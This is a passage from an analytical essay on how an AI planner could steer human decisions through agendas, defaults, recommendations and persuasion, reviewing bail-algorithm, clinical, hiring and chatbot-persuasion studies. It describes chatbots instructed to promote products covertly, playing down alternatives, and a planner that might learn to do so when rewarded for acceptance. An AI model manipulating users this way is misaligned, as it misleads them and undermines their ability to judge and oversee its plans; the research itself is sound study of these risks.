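| $0 | $100 million | $50 million |
| $20 million | $80 million | $30 million |
| $40 million | $60 million | $10 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | none |

The worse her alternative, the further the setter can move her from what she wants. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive replacement if the old bridge is in worse condition. If it is bad enough, they may approve a bridge they all think is too expensive, because the cheaper one they would all prefer isn't on the ballot.

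They also proposed a test using school districts in Oregon, which needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit based on the district's spending in 1916. Districts that had spent little then had a very low fallback sixty years later, often zero. If school boards behave like the setter in the model, those districts should spend more on schools than otherwise similar ones. If competition gives voters the budget they want, the 1916 limit should make no difference to spending.

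The fallback here is a default, but it works differently from the pension default, which employees kept out of inertia or because they took it for advice. The chooser in this model has no inertia. She compares her two options correctly, leaves the default every time because leaving is better, and ends up with $80 million. More time, clearer figures or a randomised layout would not help her.

She would gain from a better fallback or a second proposal. Romer and Rosenthal point out that voters can be better off if the setter may raise some tax without asking them, since this guarantees them something if they refuse. For the same reason they doubted zero-base budgeting, which makes every programme start again from nothing. An AI planner that offers a company one rescue plan a day before its money runs out is in the same position as a setter whose voters get nothing if they refuse. If it had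 offered the same plan six months earlier, the company could have refused and looked for another.

Rival planners can remove the setter's power, but only if each aims to have its own plan chosen. Against an offer of $80 million, a rival would then propose $79 million, and the bidding would continue down to the chooser's ideal of $50 million. If both planners favour large projects, regardless of whose plan is chosen, neither has a reason to undercut the other. Drexler's proposal therefore needs several planners that compete for the user's approval or have different aims.

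Allowing the planner to make a series of offers doesn't give it more power over a single chooser, who can refuse any offer that is worse than what she already has. A committee is more exposed. Imagine three members who will each get $30 million for their departments if nothing passes, and a setter who wants the money for something else. Each proposal needs two votes:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Setter |
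|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | $30m | $30m | $30m | $0 |
| First proposal | $31m | $31m | $0 | $28m |
| Second proposal | $32m | $0 | $1m | $57m |
| Third proposal | $0 | $1m | $2m | $87m |

Each proposal benefits two members, who vote for it, and after three votes the setter has nearly everything. These members consider only the current vote, but looking ahead wouldn't be enough to protect them. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* that, in a broad class of problems that includes dividing money, a setter who can adapt each proposal to the result of the last vote gets her favourite outcome, whatever the original fallback and however sophisticated the voters. A board that let an AI planner keep revising a plan until a majority agreed would give it the same opportunity.

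## When an algorithm advises a professional

Many of the people in the experiments so far were shoppers, students or volunteers, who had little experience of the decision and didn't have to defend it afterwards. Someone choosing among an AI planner's proposals for a company or government department would probably be a trained professional who makes such decisions regularly and has to answer for them. Judges who set bail are in that position, and many American courts already give them an algorithm's advice.

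After an arrest, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can go home before trial. If the judge requires money bail, the defendant stays in jail until someone pays it. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

### Adding a recommendation to a risk score

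A bail algorithm can give judges a prediction, such as a high risk that a defendant will miss his court date, and a recommendation, such as jailing him. Courts often introduce both at once, which makes it hard to tell which changed the judges' decisions. Kentucky already had the predictions when it added recommendations, and Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this to estimate the effect of the recommendations alone.

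From March 2011, Kentucky gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24, using a checklist that mostly covered criminal record. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Within a day of the defendant arriving at jail, a court officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but not the score. The judge then decided in a few minutes.

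A law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, and high-risk cases still came with no recommendation. A judge who disagreed had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The law recommended far more leniency than judges had been showing. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 percent. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4. The algorithm's predictions could be used with either cutoff, so choosing 14 was a policy decision.

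Albright compared decisions in about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. High-risk cases had no recommendation in either period, so they indicate how the other cases would have changed without one, provided nothing else affected the two groups differently. The rate of release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points more among low- and moderate-risk cases than among high-risk ones, an increase of about 50 percent from the starting rate of 31 percent.

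That figure is an upper bound on the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level. Some judges may not have heard it before. If learning that a defendant was low risk made them more lenient, the 50 percent would include the effect of that information.

Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the risk levels by comparing defendants on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Before the law, defendants just on the low side were 7.9 percentage points more likely to get release without money bail than those just on the moderate side. Afterwards the gap was 9.9 points. The first gap is 80 percent of the second, which suggests that judges had been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases.

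At the boundary between moderate and high risk, the gap grew from 6.5 points before the law to 12.7 after it, an increase of 6.2. If judges had used the label in 80 percent of cases before the law, its full effect at this boundary would be at most 6.5 / 0.8, or about 8.1 points. Using it in the remaining 20 percent of cases would then add at most 1.6 points, so the recommendation would account for 4.6 to 6.2 points of the increase. Judges granted release without money bail in 16 percent of cases just above the cutoff, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions near the cutoff by 30 to 40 percent.

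This range allows for uncertainty about the label but not for sampling error, and the 80 percent is a rough estimate. Albright also looked at defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, a check that does not depend on that estimate. Any judge could see without an algorithm that these defendants were low risk. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in this group too, from 66 percent.

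### Sharing the blame

Everyone can see a judge's mistake if she releases a defendant without bail and he commits a crime, but if she sets bail that he can't pay, nobody will know whether he would have committed one. Albright suggests that the recommendation made the visible mistake less damaging to the judge, because if she had followed it she could blame the legislature. This could matter a good deal to a judge who has to win elections.

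In Albright's model, P_m is the chance that a defendant released without bail will commit a crime or miss court, and c_m is the blame the judge would then get. P_d is the chance that money bail would keep him in jail, and c_d is what jailing him would cost the judge. She requires money bail if

P_m × c_m > P_d × c_d.

Suppose she weighs the blame at 10 units and jailing someone at 1 unit, and money bail keeps half of defendants in jail. The right-hand side is 0.5, so she requires bail from anyone whose risk is above 5 percent. If the recommendation halves the blame to 5 units, she requires bail only when the risk is above 10 percent. A defendant with a risk of 7 percent now goes home without paying, while one with a risk of 20 percent faces bail either way.

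The Kentucky results fit this explanation but don't test it directly. They mainly count against the idea that the recommendation influenced judges only by giving them information about risk. Judges may also have felt they ought to follow the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. To isolate the effect of blame, a researcher would have to change who is blamed for a bad outcome while keeping the recommendation the same.

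Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Some New York judges said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney's office requested low bail for someone who was released and went on to kill. The district attorney then faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

### How most judges could overrule advice that worked

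Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied the same Kentucky law and concluded that it had little effect. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it had fallen below where it started. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share would have risen by 37 points. The median judge granted release without money bail to 37 percent of these defendants, and so overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70 percent and others to almost nobody.

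The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they count different things. Albright counts decisions not to require money, while Stevenson and Doleac's figures of 63 and 67 percent include defendants who paid to get out. Suppose the law led judges to drop money bail for 15 defendants in 100, and 11 of them would otherwise have paid and been released. Lenient decisions would rise by 15 percentage points, but releases would rise by only four. The 11 would still benefit by keeping their money.

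The other reason is that a large proportional increase can leave most decisions unchanged if few were lenient to begin with. These are Albright's estimates for each 100 cases, with the first row showing the upper bound:

| Cases | Lenient without the recommendation | Lenient with it | Not lenient despite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31 | 46 | 54 |
| Close to the high-risk cutoff | 16 | 21 or 22 | 78 or 79 |
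| Misdemeanours with no risk factors | 66 | 81 | 19 |

Close to the cutoff, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by up to 40 percent, yet judges still overruled it more than three-quarters of the time. Both results would occur if most of these defendants were much riskier than judges would tolerate, even with some protection from blame. The override rate is therefore a poor measure of influence, since it depends on how far the advice is from what judges would have done anyway. Judges would very rarely overrule a recommendation that repeated their usual decisions, but it would have no effect on what they decided.

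Recommendations can also have little or no effect on decisions. Virginia introduced a tool in 2002 to identify low-risk, non-violent offenders who could get a lighter punishment than the sentencing guidelines called for, such as probation instead of jail. Stevenson and Doleac report that the share of eligible offenders who got a lighter punishment went from 34 to 33 percent.

### Whether overruling the algorithm helps

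A judge might overrule an algorithm because she has information that the algorithm lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges' overrides improved on the algorithm's recommendations, using 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm recommended detention for the 16 percent of defendants with the highest risk score for new crimes, and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 12 percent of the release recommendations and 54 percent of the detention recommendations.

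Some of those departures involved less disagreement with the algorithm than it seems, because Angelova and colleagues count everyone who got out before trial as released, including people who paid bail. A judge who set bail for a high-risk defendant would therefore count as overruling the algorithm if the defendant paid.

The judges did respond to the advice. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Part of this drop could be due to the risk score itself, which rose from 5 to 6 on the judge's report at the same threshold.

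To judge the quality of the overrides, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same number of people. Suppose a judge releases 80 defendants out of 100, and 13 of them miss court or commit a new crime. If only 11 of the 80 defendants the algorithm rated least risky would have done so, her departures from its ranking led to two more defendants missing court or committing a new crime, with the same number released.

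She would have jailed some of the algorithm's 80, so nobody saw how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score. Angelova and colleagues used the pattern across judges to estimate how often defendants would get into trouble if a judge released all of them.

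On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. The calculation assumes that judges care only about preventing missed hearings and new crimes, as the law in that city requires, but the results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants.

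The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to jail low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event, but Albright points out that it could also reflect a greater fear of blame.

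Most of these judges would have got better results if the algorithm had influenced them more. Similarly, a person's power to reject an AI's plan is useful only if she can tell when to use it. She may have information about her organisation that the AI lacks, as the best judges had about defendants, or she may reject good plans for bad reasons.

### Wrong advice to doctors

The bail algorithms predicted risk reasonably well, so we can learn little from the judges' decisions about whether professionals would notice bad advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial designed to test whether doctors notice bad advice from GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

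The 44 doctors, who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult the AI's suggestions or ignore them. The researchers inserted clinically significant mistakes into the suggestions for one randomly chosen group and gave the other group error-free suggestions. About 70 percent of the doctors consulted the AI. Doctors given the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician. So neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the AI fully protected them.

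No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show how many of the same mistakes doctors would have made unaided. The difference between the groups may partly reflect good advice raising one group's scores, as well as bad advice lowering the other's. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Correct AI advice made them much more accurate, and incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than at baseline.

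An older experiment with mammograms found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 images with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. There were no unaided readings here either, and some of the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder. But very experienced radiologists misread fewer than one in five of the images with correct suggestions, so they are unlikely to have misread more than half of the others if they had read them alone.

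These radiologists had seen the supposed AI be right ten times in a row before it made a mistake. Given that record, it was reasonable to trust it, but their trust left them poorly prepared for its errors. A planner that is usually right would put its users in the same position.

### Biased advice about job applicants

A hiring experiment gives a clearer comparison with unaided choices. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers matched the white and non-white candidates on the quality of their work histories, and indicated race through names and membership of student and cultural groups.

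Each participant did one round without AI, one with AI recommendations that treated white and non-white candidates equally, and two with biased recommendations. The AI was simulated so the researchers could control its bias. In the moderate version, it was about as biased as real language models screening résumés. For well-paid jobs, that meant favouring white candidates over Black ones about 84 percent of the time and over Hispanic ones 61 percent of the time. In the severe version, it always recommended candidates from the same group. Some participants saw biases that matched common American stereotypes, and others saw the reverse.

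Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, and the neutral AI didn't change this. With a biased AI, they chose the group it preferred up to 90 percent of the time. They would presumably have chosen that group about half the time unaided, so the bias shifted their choices by up to around 40 percentage points, similar to the effect of the organ-donor default. Participants closely followed the AI whether its bias was moderate or severe, and whether it favoured white or non-white candidates.

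The equal quality of the candidates probably made the AI more influential. Someone who sees no difference between two applicants loses nothing by choosing the one the AI suggests. Each decision looks defensible on its own, so the discrimination is visible only across many decisions. A large difference in quality would have given participants a reason to overrule the AI, but the experiment doesn't show how often they would have done so. If a planner offers several plans that all look excellent, its users will often be choosing between near-equals too.

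HR Dive quotes Wilson as saying that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless these were obvious. Participants' opinions of the AI's recommendations affected their choices, but under some conditions its bias influenced even people who thought the advice was poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand made people 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

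### What expertise and accountability change

Expertise seems to help most when it lets someone check the answer independently. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, who presumably needed the help less. The gains were much smaller when the AI's answers were biased.

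General familiarity with the task may not be enough. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference in the résumé experiment, which had no correct answer for an experienced recruiter to recognise. An executive who has approved dozens of plans may have the same difficulty with an AI's proposal if she can't check its forecasts. Her experience will help more if the plan resembles one she has seen succeed or fail.

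Accountability could make people check advice more carefully, but it also gives them a reason to follow advice they doubt. Suppose a manager thinks the plan an AI recommends has a 20 percent chance of failing and another plan has a 15 percent chance. If the recommended plan fails, she can say she followed the system her company bought, so she will get only 5 units of blame. If she overrules the AI and her choice fails, she will get 10. Her expected blame is 1 unit for the recommended plan and 1.5 for the other, so she can expect less blame if she chooses the plan she considers worse. Overruling the AI would reduce her expected blame only if she thought the other plan had less than a 10 percent chance of failing.

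Albright cites a school therapist who described this pressure on professionals who are inclined to let someone go when an algorithm has labeled that person high risk. Some evidence suggests that removing the protection also affects decisions. In a study Albright cites, the American immigration agency's release rates fell by 50 percent after it removed release recommendations from its algorithm, although the algorithm's predictions changed at the same time.

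Fear of blame is not always decisive. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city released more than half the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, though some had to pay to be released. How strongly accountability favours a recommendation probably depends on which decisions a person has to justify. In Kentucky, a judge had to give a reason for overruling the recommendation but not for following it. A company that required its managers to explain only their departures from an AI's plan would give them the same incentive to agree.

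## When a conversational AI presents the options

The algorithms in the bail and medical studies mostly gave their advice in a fixed form, such as a score, a label or a suggested diagnosis. A conversational AI can also explain its advice, answer questions and adapt its case to the user. It can therefore favour an option in a list through what it says for and against each one, as well as through the order in which it lists them. A developer who wants to limit an AI planner's influence needs to know which has the larger effect, because shuffling the plans would address only the order.

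### Choosing a book by search or by chat

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured placement separately from persuasion. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page. The others described what they wanted to a chatbot, which fetched five books at a time and showed them in a swipeable row. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

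In every group, the software promoted a random fifth of the displayed titles. If promotion had no effect, readers would have chosen a promoted title about 20 percent of the time.

The search software moved two of the ten books on each page to the top. In one chat group, the promoted book came first in the row but kept a neutral description. In the other three chat groups, the researchers also told the model to persuade people to choose the promoted book. One of these three groups got a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each one. In another, the researchers told the model to hide what it was doing.

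After choosing, readers could keep their book or take a dollar instead. They then learned which titles the system had promoted and could change their minds. All figures are percentages of readers, except in the last column, which gives changes in percentage points:

| How the system promoted titles | Chose a promoted title | Noticed any bias | Kept the book | Change after learning of the promotion |
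|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | 22.4 | 11.7 | 33.1 | −1.2 |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8 | 10.7 | 30.3 | −3.2 |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2 | 22.3 | 37.6 | −5.2 |
| Chat, persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5 | 39.9 | 38.7 | −5.0 |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7 | 14.6 | 38.2 | −5.2 |

Placement alone had little effect. It raised the share of people choosing a promoted title to about 7 percentage points above chance in the chat and 2 points above on the search page, though the 2-point gain could be luck. When the model also argued for the promoted title, that share rose by another 34 points (interval about 25 to 43). The five models did not differ detectably in persuasiveness.

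Without promotion, 80 readers in 100 would have chosen a title other than the promoted ones. Assuming promotion didn't put any reader off a title, placement in the chat moved 7 of those 80 to a promoted title, while placement and open persuasion together moved 41, or about half. The combined effect is about as large as the default effect in the organ-donor experiment.

Placement had a weak effect in the chat, but in proportion it was fairly close to the effect in the Expedia searches. Coming first raised a book's chance of being chosen by about a third, not much less than the 38 percent rise in bookings for a hotel moved to the top of Expedia's list. The tasks also differed, since readers had to choose a book, and five books are quicker to look through than 30 hotels.

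### What readers noticed

In the two placement groups, about 11 percent of readers said the system was biased, but those readers were not much better than chance at naming the promoted titles. Some people apparently report bias even when they have seen little sign of it. When the model persuaded openly, 22 percent reported bias, and 80 percent of the titles they named were promoted. When the model hid its intent, 15 percent did, which is too close to the placement groups' figure to distinguish the two.

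Salvi and colleagues combined these answers into an accuracy score. For each reader, they calculated the share of the titles named that the system had really promoted, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias, and then averaged the results. The score was 3 percent for search placement, 4 percent for chat placement, 18 percent for open persuasion and under 10 percent for hidden persuasion. However, hidden persuasion also swayed about 20 fewer readers in 100 than open persuasion.

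The score reached only 35 percent in the group with labels and a warning, where 60 percent of readers said they had noticed no bias. Some of them may have understood the labels but not considered openly declared promotion to be bias. The labels and warning lowered the share choosing a promoted title by 6 points. This fall could be due to chance, though the interval also includes a fall of 15 points. The researchers ran this group and the hidden-persuasion group a few weeks after the other three, so comparing these two groups with the earlier ones depends on the samples being alike.

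Readers kept their books at similar rates in every group. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had really convinced people, because those who had only given in to pressure should have been more likely to take the money. But in every group, more than 60 percent preferred a dollar to a book, although the books cost $7.40 on average. Most readers evidently didn't care much about the book they had picked. The similar rates would also make sense if each reader would have been about equally happy with several of the titles.

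Learning about the promotion changed few minds overall, partly because most readers had already taken the dollar. In the open-persuasion group, about 152 of 404 readers had kept their book, and 26 of them, about one in six, gave it up after learning which titles the system had promoted. In the search group, roughly one in 13 did. Some of the 152 had chosen an unpromoted title and had no reason to feel misled, so the rate may have been higher among readers who had chosen a promoted one.

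### What the models said about the other books

Salvi and colleagues used three newer models, checked against human coders, to classify the sales tactics in more than 1,200 conversations. In the open-persuasion group, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of promoted titles than in descriptions of the others. Descriptions of promoted titles also appealed to the reader's own tastes 65 percentage points more often. They contained more claims that could not be verified from the catalogue, such as how critics had received a book, though outright false claims were rare.

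The models also described the alternatives less favorably. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for unpromoted books than for promoted ones, and flat, perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. Descriptions of promoted books were 67 words longer on average.

Readers were more likely to choose a promoted title if the model attached more caveats to the other books or described them more flatly. Superlatives had no detectable link with readers' choices, perhaps because the models used them for almost every promoted title, leaving little variation to study. The models adapted their tactics to each conversation, so these links don't prove that the tactics caused the choices. For example, a model may have written more about the promoted book and less about the rest because the reader had already shown interest in it.

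When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, the difference in length fell to 29 words and the difference in flat descriptions to 8 points. Measured differences in tactics and language accounted statistically for over 90 percent of the gap between open and hidden persuasion.

If an AI planner neglected the alternatives to its preferred plan in this way, a critic who checked only for false statements would find nothing to correct. The critics Drexler proposes would therefore also need to make the best case for the alternatives, or at least notice when nobody has.

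### How far the book experiment reaches

These conditions favoured the chatbot. Readers had little to lose from a poor choice and probably had no firm preference among books they hadn't heard of. They could not compare thousands of titles, and the researchers had asked them not to look books up on the web. A manager choosing among five plans for her own company would know more about the subject and care more about the result. On the other hand, the software promoted titles at random, and a seller who chose which book to promote to each reader might do better. People who used a chatbot for months might come to trust it more, or less.

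The models also had instructions to persuade. In the placement group, where they had no such instructions, they described promoted and unpromoted titles in almost the same language. The experiment therefore measures how much a model can steer people when its developer wants it to, and an honest planner might not have this effect. But if a developer rewarded a planner for getting its plans accepted, the incentive Drexler warns about, the planner could learn to play down the alternatives without being told to.

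No group saw a preselected book, so the experiment can't show whether a default would have influenced readers more or less than persuasion did. Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian (2026), in *Agentic Marketing*, registered a trial that includes preselecting the plainly worse of two lotteries, but its participants get no advice from an AI.

### A choice with a right answer

The book experiment can't show whether persuasion left readers worse off, because they might be just as happy with a promoted book as with another. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave people a choice between two investments, one of which was certain to pay more.

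Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how many to put into a fund that tracked an invented share index. The amount had to be at least 15 and was the same in every period. The investor then chose between two providers of the fund. Provider A charged 2 units on each payment and took 9 percent of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and took 3 percent. If x is the payment in each period, the final value is proportional to

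(x − 2) × 0.91 with Provider A, and

(x − 6) × 0.97 with Provider B.

The index multiplies both results by the same number, so changes in it never affect which provider is better. With payments of 50, A gives 43.68 and B gives 42.68. With payments of 100, A gives 89.18 and B gives 91.18. A is better for payments up to 66, and B is better for payments of 67 or more.

One group chose without advice. Other investors first exchanged messages with an adviser, which was either a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or another participant. The researchers told each chatbot to promote a provider picked at random. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider randomly assigned to them. These are the percentages of investors who chose the better provider:

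| Adviser | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the worse provider | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87 | 34 | 53 points |
| Chatbot, presented as a bank's | 90 | 35 | 55 points |
| Ordinary participant | 80 | 49 | 31 points |
| Professional financial adviser | 82 | 38 | 44 points |

Without advice, 64 percent chose the better provider. Assuming nobody rejected a provider because the chatbot promoted it, a neutrally presented chatbot that promoted the worse provider misled nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen correctly. A chatbot that promoted the better provider corrected about two-thirds of those who would otherwise have chosen wrongly.

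The chatbot that gave this good advice had been instructed to promote a provider that happened to be the better one. A chatbot without that instruction would probably have made the same recommendation. When the researchers simply asked the model which provider was better for 1,000 different investors, it was right 99 percent of the time.

An investor who doesn't know whose interests a chatbot serves could still gain from using it. If chatbots promote the better provider a fraction q of the time, the expected percentage of correct choices is 87.2q + 34.4(1 − q). This exceeds the 63.7 percent that investors achieved on their own if q is above about 0.55. A competent adviser with no stake in the outcome should easily exceed that threshold, but one working for a firm that earns more from the worse product might not.

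### Why investors followed the chatbot

The experiment isolates persuasion better than the book experiment does, because investors always chose between the same two providers and knew both sets of fees. Investors in the bank group also knew that another participant, playing the bank, could profit from their choice, but not which choice would benefit the bank. They followed the chatbot as closely as investors who had no such warning.

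Greubel and colleagues looked separately at investors who paid in 67 units or more. Without advice, 88 percent of them chose the better provider, but only 48 percent did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. The researchers therefore question whether financial literacy is enough to protect people. But these investors may not have calculated which provider was better. Provider B charges the lower management fee, so simply picking the lower percentage gives the right answer for large payments and the wrong one for small payments. Among investors who paid in 66 units or less, only 28 percent chose correctly without advice. People who had calculated the two final values might have been much harder to mislead.

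Few investors had a reason to do the calculation, because choosing the worse provider cost them less than 10 pence at the index's average rate of growth. A similar mistake with a real pension could cost thousands of pounds over 30 years.

The chatbots were clearly more persuasive than ordinary participants. The comparison with professional advisers is less certain because only 200 investors had a professional adviser. Human and AI advisers exchanged similar numbers of messages with investors, and both based their arguments mostly on fees. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score the transcripts for persuasiveness, without labels identifying the human advisers. It gave the chatbots an average of 6.2 out of 9 and the people 4.7, and this difference accounted for much of the gap in success. GPT-5 mini was scoring conversations it had conducted itself, which may have favored the chatbots,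 although a model from Anthropic produced similar results. Investors also knew whether their adviser was a person or an AI, so part of the gap could come from greater trust in machines on a question about numbers.

Investors rated the neutrally presented chatbot only slightly lower when it promoted the worse provider (3.8 out of 5) than when it promoted the better one (4.1). A company that relied on satisfaction scores to find a misleading adviser would see only this small difference.

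### Which products the AI mentions

In the fund experiment, the researchers had set the menu before the chatbot said anything. Most shopping assistants also influence which products come up. Zac and Gal (2025) studied how this affects spending on real purchases in *The price of advice*.

In an experiment that Zac and Gal describe in a ProMarket article, 265 people each received 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and kept the change. Some used ordinary online search, while others got help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products within their budget. All three chatbot groups spent more than the search group, but the products they bought had no better user ratings. The difference in spending was largest with the steering version, at more than one euro on average.

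Ratings are a rough measure of quality, and a more expensive T-shirt may last longer without getting a higher rating. The groups were also small, about 66 people each if equal in size, so the amount of extra spending is uncertain.

Unlike the models in the book experiment, the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini had no instructions to sell anything. Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to which products appeared. Amazon's search tends to favour bestsellers, whereas the chatbots tended to suggest established brands, which often cost more. Zac and Gal also found slightly more positive and emotional language in the steering version. One chatbot suggested that a shopper looking for a black T-shirt "invest just a bit more" in better quality.

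Participants who used chatbots reported less trust and found the task harder than those who used search, yet they spent more. Distrust may do little to protect people if they still choose from the products the chatbot mentions. An AI planner could similarly keep proposing the best-known kind of plan, such as a merger with a large competitor, even if nobody intended it to. Randomizing the order of the options or describing them neutrally would not add a cheaper plan that the AI never mentioned.

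### Looking beyond the list

A user could correct a narrow menu by adding her own options. The book and fund experiments can't show how often people would do this. Readers could ask the chatbot for more titles but were not supposed to search elsewhere, and investors had only two providers.

*Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) addresses the question more directly by linking people's conversations with AI assistants to their later browsing at 20 large online shops. Iannelli and Ai both work for Scrunch AI, a commercial vendor, and do not disclose how many people they studied, so their results need independent confirmation.

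When an assistant named a specific product, about 2.1 percent of answers led to a visit to that product's page within a day, compared with 0.02 percent in the same people's earlier weeks. Visits to products it had not named also rose, from 1.4 per 100 answers to between 2.6 and 3.5. So for every two extra shoppers who looked at the named product, at least one extra shopper looked at something else, though some looked at both. After a recommendation, people viewed two or more products in 31 percent of their visits to the shop, compared with 26 percent of their other visits.

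Shoppers therefore don't seem to treat an assistant's answer as a closed list. But Iannelli and Ai recorded page views, so the alternatives may have had little effect on what people bought. Shoppers also had little need to think of alternatives themselves, because the shop displayed other products and had its own search box.

An AI planner's user has no such shop to browse. If she wants a plan that isn't on the menu, she must devise it herself or find someone else who can. She could also ask the planner for more plans, but it would choose and describe those too.

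## Whether the effects grow with stakes and complexity

A reader who took a promoted book over a better one lost very little, and investors who picked the wrong fund typically lost less than 10 pence. A company that picked the wrong plan could lose years of work, and its managers would find an AI planner's proposals much harder to compare than two funds with different fees. The higher stakes may weaken the effect of presentation, because people have more reason to look past it. But the difficulty of the choice may strengthen that effect, because people are less able to look past the presentation and may rely on the suggestion on the screen.

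Stakes and complexity don't always rise together. A home seller who gets two offers on identical terms, one for $400,000 and one for $410,000, has a lot at stake but an easy choice. Finding the best of 40 phone contracts is hard, although little depends on it. Strategic plans are usually both important and hard to compare, so we need to know separately how stakes and complexity change the effects of defaults, order and menus.

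### Paying people to get it right

Economists have often dismissed psychologists' experiments, arguing that people would stop making mistakes if enough money were at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for very large rewards. Each student answered two questions for no bonus and then two of a different kind for a bonus. The bonus for a correct answer was $1.30 in some sessions, chosen at random, and $130 in the others, more than the median student's monthly income.

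One kind of question tested anchoring. Each student saw either a low number (19 or 20) or a high one (80 or 81), depending on the last digit of their phone number. The student then said, for example, whether light takes more or fewer than that number of minutes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and estimated the time.

Other questions tested reasoning. In one, 1 percent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 percent of women who have it and for 9.6 percent of women who don't. A woman with a positive result has about an 8 percent chance of cancer, but most people give a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is. The students also did a logic puzzle with cards and some short trick questions. In one of these, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings,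 but it costs 5.

Students playing for $130 spent 39 percent longer on the questions than those playing for $1.30. On the trick questions, the share of correct answers rose from 38 to 48 percent. Accuracy did not detectably improve on any other task. On the cancer question and a similar one about car accidents, both stated in percentages, the share of correct answers fell from 11 to about 8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

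The large bonus had no detectable effect on anchoring either. Each extra point on the anchor raised the average estimate by 0.49 points when the bonus was small and by 0.51 when it was large. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 0.14 to a rise of about 0.17. Even a fall of 0.14 would have left about 70 percent of the anchor's effect.

These results surprised specialists. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 people, mostly experimental economists, to predict them. On average, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by a quarter and the large bonus to improve it by another quarter.

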